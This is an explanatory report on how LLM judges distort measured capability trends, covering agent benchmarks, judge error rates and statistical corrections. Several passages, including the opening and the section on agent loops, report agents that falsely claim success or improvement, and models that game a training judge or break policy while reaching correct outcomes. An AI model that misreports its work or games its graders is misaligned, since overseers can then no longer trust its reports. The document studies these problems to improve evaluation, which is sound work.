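A change in how honestly agents report their failures can distort the measured trend in capability. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes, 10% of admitted failures and 50% of failures reported as successes. An older agent completes 50% of its tasks and falsely reports success in 79% of its failures. A newer agent completes 60% and falsely reports success in 13% of its failures. The measured score falls from 66% to 60% because the newer agent admits most of its failures. If the two false-report rates were swapped, the score would rise from 53% to 71%, and a real gain of 10 points would look like 18.

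### Longer records

Long trajectories make false passes more likely because the evidence against a false report may be in a single screenshot that the judge overlooks or never sees. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, measured how often two older judges agreed with people on the work of Operator, an OpenAI agent whose trajectories often exceed 100 screenshots. Agreement fell sharply as the number of steps grew. One judge looked only at the final screenshot, and the other was overloaded with all of them.

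Shrinking screenshots so that a judge can be given more of them can make it less accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people on 931 smartphone trajectories. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy was 91.2% with 16 screenshots at a quarter of full resolution and 86.6% with 192 screenshots at one sixty-fourth, at about the same cost.

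An incomplete record can also make a judge too strict. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined the cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of the 48 errors were successes marked as failures, most often because the methods relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B judging the same trajectories, most errors were in the opposite direction, with 71 of the 78 being failures marked as successes. In many of these, the agent had completed only part of the task or had ignored a condition such as "nearest".

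Sometimes even the full record doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. In a small pilot reported in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly revise a product and measured each revision with simulated users the agent could not access. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the rounds brought none. A strong judge read the product's text and every change, yet 44% of the revisions it accepted had made the product worse. On a second task, where the product itself showed whether the agent had succeeded, the judge accepted no false improvements.

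### Web agents against expert labels

Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 trajectories by four agents on five web benchmarks. Overall, a GPT-4o judge overestimated the success rates of all four agents, though it underestimated two agents on WorkArena++, a set of office tasks. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks underestimated all four agents overall, accepting only 56% of the trajectories the experts labeled successful. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

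The table shows the results on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common types of websites. Each of the four agents attempted about 78 tasks.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |

The rules understated the improvement from weaker to stronger agents. They missed about 4 points of Llama's success and 24 points of Claude's, so they showed a 12-point difference between the two instead of the real 33 points.

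The judge overestimated Llama by 5 points, Qwen by 19, GPT-4o by 8 and Claude by 9, so its error did not grow or shrink steadily as the experts' scores rose. It slightly overstated the difference between Llama and Claude, at 37 points instead of 33, but showed only about half of the 22-point difference between Qwen and Claude. It also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts had put Qwen 9 points lower.

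Across all four agents, the judge accepted 89% of the successes and 24% of the failures. If those rates had been the same for each agent, the overestimate would have shrunk from about 16 points for Llama to 5 for Claude. It didn't follow that pattern, so the judge must have been much more lenient toward some agents than others. With so few tasks per agent, some of this variation could be chance.

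### Published scores and human grading

By early 2025, developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues tested six agents on 300 new tasks from 136 websites, with at least two people grading each attempt. Operator succeeded on 61% of the tasks, and Browser Use, an open-source agent, succeeded on 30%. Both had scored close to 90% on WebVoyager, so the older benchmark made both look more capable and did not show the large difference between them.

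Part of the drop came from harder tasks. A simple agent that only searched Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample of the new ones. WebVoyager's judge also contributed to the drop. It read the agent's final response along with the screenshots, and Xue and colleagues found that false statements in those responses often led it to accept failures. When it graded the new tasks using GPT-4o, its verdicts matched human ones only 74% of the time. Because the tasks and the grading changed together, the comparison can't show how much of the 90% was due to the judge.

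The researchers then designed a judge called WebJudge, which ignores the final response. It first lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then scores every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those that score at least 3. Finally, it compares the requirements with the remaining screenshots and the list of actions. WebJudge's verdicts matched people's 84% of the time using GPT-4o and 86% using the newer o4-mini. Its success rates differed from the human ones by an average of 7.8 points with GPT-4o and 3.8 with o4-mini.

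The last column of the next table follows from the success rates and the judge's agreement with people on each agent.

| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini | Failures accepted with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% | 14% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% | 14% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% | 21% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% | 16% |
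| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% | 28% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% | 37% |

With GPT-4o, WebJudge overestimated the four weaker agents by an average of 8 points and the two stronger ones by 7. Because these errors were similar, its estimate of the average difference between the two groups was nearly right, at 28 points compared with 29 according to people. With o4-mini, WebJudge underestimated every agent, but it underestimated the stronger ones more, which reduced the estimated difference to 26 points.

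The trend measured with GPT-4o was nearly correct because two errors offset each other. If the judge had kept the error rates it had on the weaker agents, it would have shown only about 21 of the 29 points. But it accepted about a third of the stronger agents' failures, compared with a sixth of the weaker agents', which widened the measured difference again. The stronger agents' failures may have been subtler, as with the mathematics solutions in earlier sections, and Operator's long trajectories may also have been harder to check. The two errors may not offset each other for the next agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that a judge's error rates on one agent don't generally apply to another.

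The table includes one model and its successor, Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Human judges recorded a gain of 27 points between them, while WebJudge recorded 24 with GPT-4o and 23 with o4-mini. Both versions of WebJudge understated the gain, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

### Completion and progress in 2026

Judges have improved since those studies. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested judges on 305 long computer tasks, each with about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order. People labeled every step of the agents' trajectories, and the judge received each whole trajectory in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots. The table shows macro-F1 scores, where 100 is perfect, for the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and for a second person who labeled the same steps independently.

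| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Does it make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The judge came close to human accuracy on completion but not on progress. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that progress can be ambiguous, for example when a step adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug. Ambiguity can't fully explain the gap, because people agreed with each other far more often than the judge agreed with them. The judge also overestimated feasibility, marking subgoals as impossible in 5% of cases, while people did so in 15%.

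Over a whole trajectory, the judge was right 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for the second person. But the benchmark's main score counts a task only if the agent completes all its feasible subgoals, which magnifies small errors, as with the legal rubrics. If mistakes were independent, the judge would get all nine subgoals right on about 58% of tasks. The real figure should be higher because mistakes probably cluster in difficult tasks. Missed completions would lower the strongest agents' scores the most.

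According to this judge, Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 completed 76.7%, 77.7% and 75.7% of the tasks, differences small enough to be due to chance. The share of steps that made progress rose from 80.7% for Opus 4.7 to 89.6% for Opus 4.8, then fell to 86.5% for Opus 5. These changes are less trustworthy than they look because the judge is weaker at recognizing progress. The accuracy figures combine all the test trajectories, so they can't show whether the judge is more lenient toward newer agents.

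### Success that breaks the rules

An agent can reach the right result in the wrong way, for example by processing the correct refund but misstating the refund policy to the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined this on τ-bench, a test of customer service for an airline and an online shop. The benchmark's original score depends mainly on whether the final database is correct. The paper used a GPT-5 judge to check six further requirements, including that the agent follows company policy, describes it accurately, reports data correctly and has done what it claims to have done.

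| Agent | Airline, outcome only | Airline, outcome and procedure | Shop, outcome only | Shop, outcome and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 68% | 16% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes broke at least one requirement. The stricter scores use a different definition of success as well as a different judge, so the original scores weren't necessarily wrong by that amount. A customer who only wants the refund might prefer the original definition, while an airline that has to answer for what its agent tells customers would probably prefer the stricter one.

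The new definition also widens some of the gaps between agents. GPT-5's lead over Mistral grew from 20 to 35 points on the airline tasks and from 11 to 42 on the shop tasks. Its lead over Kimi on the airline tasks barely changed, from 12 points to 14.

GPT-5 lost the fewest points in both settings, possibly because it was judging its own work. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had marked as breaking a requirement and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. This is good evidence that the reported violations were real, but they reviewed only those cases, so they could not find violations that the judge had missed, including any by GPT-5.

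A benchmark that adds procedural checks has to regrade its older results, as with any change of checker. On the shop tasks, Kimi scored 61% on outcome alone, and GPT-5 scored 58% on outcome and procedure together. Comparing those two scores would make GPT-5 look slightly worse, although it leads Kimi by 18 points on outcome alone and by 31 when procedure also counts.

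## How to find out which way a judge is wrong

Evaluators can't tell from a rise in a judge's scores alone whether the judge overstates or understates progress. Suppose an older model scores 50% and a newer one 60%. If the judge is perfect, the real gain is 10 points. If the judge accepts 50% of wrong answers and 60% of correct ones, the same scores would mean that the older model got everything wrong and the newer one got everything right, a real gain of 100 points. If the judge merely favors the newer model's style, the real gain could be zero. To find out which way the judge is wrong, evaluators need a second measurement, such as human grades, another judge's verdicts or a mechanical check.

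### Estimating the error rates

One method is to have people grade a sample of the answers that the judge has graded. The sample gives estimates of p, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The evaluator then solves the formula for the measured score M to get the true score b:

b = (M + q − 1) / (p + q − 1).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, a measured score of 66% corresponds to a true score of 60%. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. They show that it still works if the true score changes, as long as p and q stay the same.

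That condition often fails between generations of models. Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.8 on an older model's answers, and the true score rises from 50% to 60%. The table shows what happens if the evaluator reuses the old rates for the newer model.

| Judge's error rates on the newer model | Measured score | Measured gain | Gain corrected with old rates | Gain corrected with fresh rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
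| Unchanged | 55% → 62% | +7 | +10 | +10 |
| p falls to 0.7 | 55% → 50% | −5 | −7 | +10 |
| q falls to 0.6 | 55% → 70% | +15 | +21 | +10 |

In the last two rows, the correction makes the error worse. When the same rates are used for both models, the correction divides the measured gain by p + q − 1, which is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so it always enlarges the measured change. An evaluator who reuses old rates will therefore conclude that the judge understated the change, even when the judge overstated it.

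Fiedler tested this with the two models described earlier, treating Qwen 2.5 7B as the existing model with human labels and Gemma 3 12B as a new model without them. On biology questions, the judge's raw scores wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. On mathematics, where the models were almost equal, the correction widened a false gap from 4.6 to 8.9 points, even though the judge's overall quality did not differ significantly between the two models. Finding no significant difference in overall quality therefore does not make it safe to reuse the rates.

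Fresh labels for each model remove this bias, but the estimate can still be very imprecise. On biology, the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Even with labels on about 240 questions for each model, the corrected difference could have been anywhere from −64 to +53 points.

A corrected score can be less precise than a plain average of the human grades used to correct it. Suppose a judge has p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the model's true score is 50%, and the evaluator has 200 human grades. If the evaluator uses those grades to estimate p and q, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 9 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Averaging the 200 grades instead gives a margin of about 7 points.

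Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal p and q must be right more than about 85% of the time to beat human grades alone. Near that threshold, it does so only for models with true scores near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

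### Correcting scores with a small labeled sample

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels more directly. The judge grades a large set of answers, and people and the judge both grade a smaller random sample of n answers from the same model. Counting an accepted answer as 1 and a rejected one as 0, the estimated true score is

b = M + (1/n) × Σ (human verdict − judge verdict).

Suppose the judge accepts 66% of 10,000 answers. In a separate sample of 200, it accepts 132 and people accept 118. The judge accepted 14 too many, or 7 percentage points, so the estimated true score is 59%. The same method works for win rates if the verdicts record which of two answers is better.

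This correction also shows whether the judge overstates or understates the gain between two models. If its scores are 7 points too high for the older model and 12 points too high for the newer one, it overstates the gain by 5 points. Estimating this trend error to within 5 points can take many human labels, about 430 per model if the judge disagrees with people on 15% of answers.

Labels from an old model cannot replace new ones here either, because subtracting the same 7 points from both scores leaves the measured gain unchanged.

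*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than inverting the formula. A refined version of the method relies less on the judge when the judge's verdicts are uninformative. In Fiedler's biology test, this version correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8, and its 95% interval, from 9 to 19.5, excluded the real value. Because the judge was so poor, the estimate relied heavily on the labeled questions, and Gemma probably did better on those than on the others.

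### Why the judge saves so few labels

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much human labeling a judge can save. They considered unbiased methods that combine a random sample of human verdicts with any number of pass-or-fail verdicts from a judge. Compared with using human labels alone, the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most two. A study that needs 1,000 human labels without a judge will still need at least 500 with one, even if the judge grades a million answers.

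In this proof, the judge's accuracy is the share of answers on which it agrees with people, and the model's accuracy is its true score. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. Someone who accepted every answer would then agree with the human graders 90% of the time. A judge that agrees with the graders 90% of the time or less is therefore no better at predicting their individual verdicts than someone who accepts everything, which explains why the judge's verdicts add so little.

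The saving in human labels is often much smaller than a factor of two. For example, suppose a model's true score is 80%, and a judge accepts 87.5% of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones. The judge agrees with people on 80% of answers and gives the model the right overall score. But ρ² is only 0.14, so the judge reduces the number of human labels needed from 1,000 to about 860. Without those labels, the evaluator couldn't know that the judge's score is right.

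Dorner and colleagues found similar results on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, where a judge compares chatbots' answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two. Using the probability the judge assigned to each answer, instead of a verdict, increased the saving somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor then slightly exceeded two for a model 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

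The limit is less strict when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. Checking a short answer against a reliable key may meet this condition, but judging a difficult proof without a key often will not. For a newly released model that outperforms its judge, human labeling remains the main cost.

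### What stronger assumptions add

Evaluators can estimate the score more accurately from the same labels by assuming more about the judge. Shen and colleagues estimate the true score and both error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a plausible range. If the judge accepted 17 of 20 answers that people had marked correct, their default range for p would be about 72% to 91%. Restricting the rates reduced the mean squared error of the estimated score by up to about 9%, not counting the gains from grouping answers by the judge's confidence. The benefit is greatest when labels are scarce. But if the range excludes the real error rate, the estimate is biased, and collecting more verdicts from the judge doesn't remove the bias.

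Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, asked what evaluators can learn without human labels. If a judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts, has the same error rates for every model and is better than chance, its scores put the models in the right order. But evaluators can't tell from those scores how far apart the models are, as the example with scores of 50% and 60% shows.

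With three or more grades, even the order of the models can be uncertain. A judge might give one model mostly partial credit and another a mixture of full credit and none. Which model is better then depends on how good the partial-credit answers are, which the judge's grades can't show.

Vossler and colleagues therefore use Bayesian statistics to combine the verdicts with assumptions about the judge. They had two fairly weak judges grade 19 models on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, without the answer key. The correlation between the estimated ranking and the true one was 0.82, compared with 0.72 when they averaged the judges' scores.

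The method is much less useful for finding the sign of a trend error. In its basic form, it assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for all models except itself. A judge with constant error rates can only understate progress, so this assumption rules out overstatement. The researchers can relax it to see whether the ranking changes. On Omni-MATH, the set of olympiad problems, their 95% intervals contained the correct rank only 56% of the time under the basic assumption, and 90% when they allowed the judges to be much less consistent. But relaxing the assumption also widens the intervals, which makes them less likely to show the sign of the error.

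### Regrading old and new answers with a newer judge

If a benchmark's old answers were saved, a newer judge can regrade them. Suppose the old judge shows a gain of 3 points between two models and the new judge shows 9. The old judge may have missed real progress, or the new one may favor the newer model. Human graders can often settle this by grading a sample of the answers the judges disagree on, as Ballon and colleagues did with GPT-5's mathematics answers. They should also grade some of the answers the judges agree on, since both judges may be wrong about those.

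A newer judge is not always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model as judges on four sets of human-labeled answers. On the three sets where the judge picks the better of two answers, the paper used 18 tests to compare each model with the next size up or the next release. Only two showed a reliable improvement, both for the step from the smallest Qwen model to the second smallest. None of the MiniMax releases was reliably better than the one before.

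The benefit of a larger judge also depended on the task. Accuracy on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, rose from 46% with the smallest Qwen model to 68% with the largest. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, it went from 78% to 77%. Replacing the judge could therefore change the trend on one part of a benchmark but not another. Even MiniMax-M2.7, the latest release in the test, changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

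An upgrade can even make a judge nearly useless for measuring progress. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports on a switch from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 for scoring research proposals. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top group changed. A judge that gives almost everything the same score will show almost no improvement, however much the models improve.

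Newer judges may be better for regrading, because Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on newer models' answers usually still graded older models' answers well.

### When the judge changes partway through a series

If evaluators don't regrade earlier answers, changing judges can cause a sudden change in scores, because one judge may be more lenient than the other. Evaluators can estimate the difference by having both judges grade some of the same answers. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with five judges, estimates how lenient each judge is and subtracts the difference. Without this adjustment, changing judges could shift a model's estimated ability by up to 0.36 on a log-odds scale, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into about 59%. The adjustment reduced the error to at most 0.06, but it works only for the five judges that the benchmark has already calibrated.

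Subtracting a constant can't correct a difference in sensitivity. Suppose the old judge has p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, and its replacement has p = 0.95 and q = 0.85. Both give 55% to a model with a true score of 50%, so comparing them on that model's answers would show no difference. But the old judge shows only half of any real gain, and the new one shows 80%. If true scores rise from 40% to 50% to 60%, and the new judge takes over after the second model, the measured gains are 5 points and then 8. Steady progress then looks like acceleration, and the scores don't jump at the switch in a way that would reveal the cause.

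Keeping the same judge avoids this problem. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) freezes the grader as part of the benchmark, because switching to a judge from another company changed the level of the scores, though not the order of the models. Freezing a judge is difficult because a company may change the model behind a product name. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) checked for such changes by having each judge grade the same 12 essays repeatedly during the study. The essays stay the same, so if their scores shift by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

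Regrading a fixed set of old answers shows whether the judge has changed, but not whether an unchanged judge treats newer models differently. The judge may grade the old answers as it always has while accepting far more of a newer model's mistakes, so the set also needs human-graded answers from each new model.

A frozen judge's verdicts also vary by chance. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), regrading the same MT-Bench answers changed which model led in about 12% of cases with one version of Claude Sonnet as the judge and 15% with another. A small difference between an old score and a regraded one may therefore be noise. Evaluators can estimate the noise by running each judge several times on the same answers.

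### Comparing a training judge with a held-out one

When developers train a model to raise one judge's scores, they can check whether the gains are real by also scoring the model with a held-out judge, one not used in training. In the rubric experiments, the held-out judge's scores fell while the training judge's scores kept rising.

The comparison reveals only the errors that the two judges don't share. Suppose a model really improves by 5 points. Both judges give it 8 undeserved points for sounding thorough, and the training judge gives it another 12 for a trick the model learned in training. The training judge then shows a gain of 25 points and the held-out judge a gain of 13. The difference correctly suggests that the training judge overstates the gain, but by 12 points instead of 20. Without the trick, both judges would show a gain of 13 points, and the comparison would reveal no error.

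Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes, as leading models often do. Yang, Hou and Yang found that taking a majority vote of five verdicts from the smallest Qwen judge raised its accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels that mixed models from different companies also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. Before relying on a held-out judge, an evaluator should therefore use human-labeled answers to measure how strongly its errors correlate with the training judge's.

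Judges can also agree because of a flaw in the test. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges score, on seven qualities, two small models that coach dental hygiene students. One model led in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and quality, but part of its lead arose because some of the other model's answers had been cut off. DeShong and colleagues conclude that only experts who grade without seeing the judges' scores can show whether the judges are right.

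### Comparing with tasks that a computer can check

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that when every score on a leaderboard depends on a judge, there is no fixed reference for detecting changes in the judge. Tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass tests or writing a formal proof, could provide one. If models improve by 30 points on programming tests and by only 5 points on reports graded by a judge, the judge may be missing progress.

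The models may also have improved more at programming than at writing reports, because programming is easier to train: developers can reward a model automatically for passing tests. The two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty. If the older model already wrote acceptable reports 90% of the time, a newer one could gain at most 10 percentage points. For the same reasons, a steeper trend on judged tasks is weak evidence that the judge overstates progress. The mechanical check may also be wrong, as on WebArena, where the rules missed far more of the strongest agent's successes than of the weakest agent's.

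A better test uses the same answers for both measurements. The evaluator has the judge grade both models' answers without seeing the test results or answer key, then compares the judge's measured gain with the mechanical one. If programs improved by 30 points on the tests but by 20 in the judge's grades, the judge understated progress on those programs by 10 points. Differences between tasks can't explain the gap, because the tasks are identical. Fiedler's experiments followed this design.

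The judge may make different errors on tasks that a computer can't check. For example, a judge that misses subtle improvements in programs may still be too generous to well-written reports. Even when a model writes both a Lean proof and a prose proof of the same theorem, the computer checks only the Lean version. The prose may skip a step that the Lean version includes, so a judge that rejects the prose could be right.

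### What a benchmark would have to publish

To let readers determine whether its judge overstates or understates progress, a benchmark would have to publish the following for every model in its chart:

- the model's answers and the judge's verdict on each, so that others can regrade them
- human grades for a random sample of those answers, from people who did not see the judge's verdicts
- the judge's p and q on that model's answers, with margins of error, or the human and judge win rates if the benchmark uses pairwise comparisons
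- the exact version of the judge, its instructions and the rules for reading its verdicts, with both old and new scores whenever any of these changed
- how much the scores vary when the same judge grades the same answers again
- any known connection between the judge and the model, including whether the developer trained the model on that judge's answers or verdicts

Most of these items resemble the reporting standards that Fiedler and Yang, Hou and Yang propose. Publishing error rates separately for each model matters most, because rates averaged over all models can hide the change in error rates that distorts a trend.

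With this information, a reader can subtract the human score from the judge's score for each model, then subtract the older model's difference from the newer model's. If the improvement is real, a positive result means that the judge overstated it, and a negative result means that the judge understated it. If the margin of error includes zero, the data do not show which of these happened. Fiedler advises evaluators to make a weaker claim then, rather than look for the correction that gives the most favorable result.
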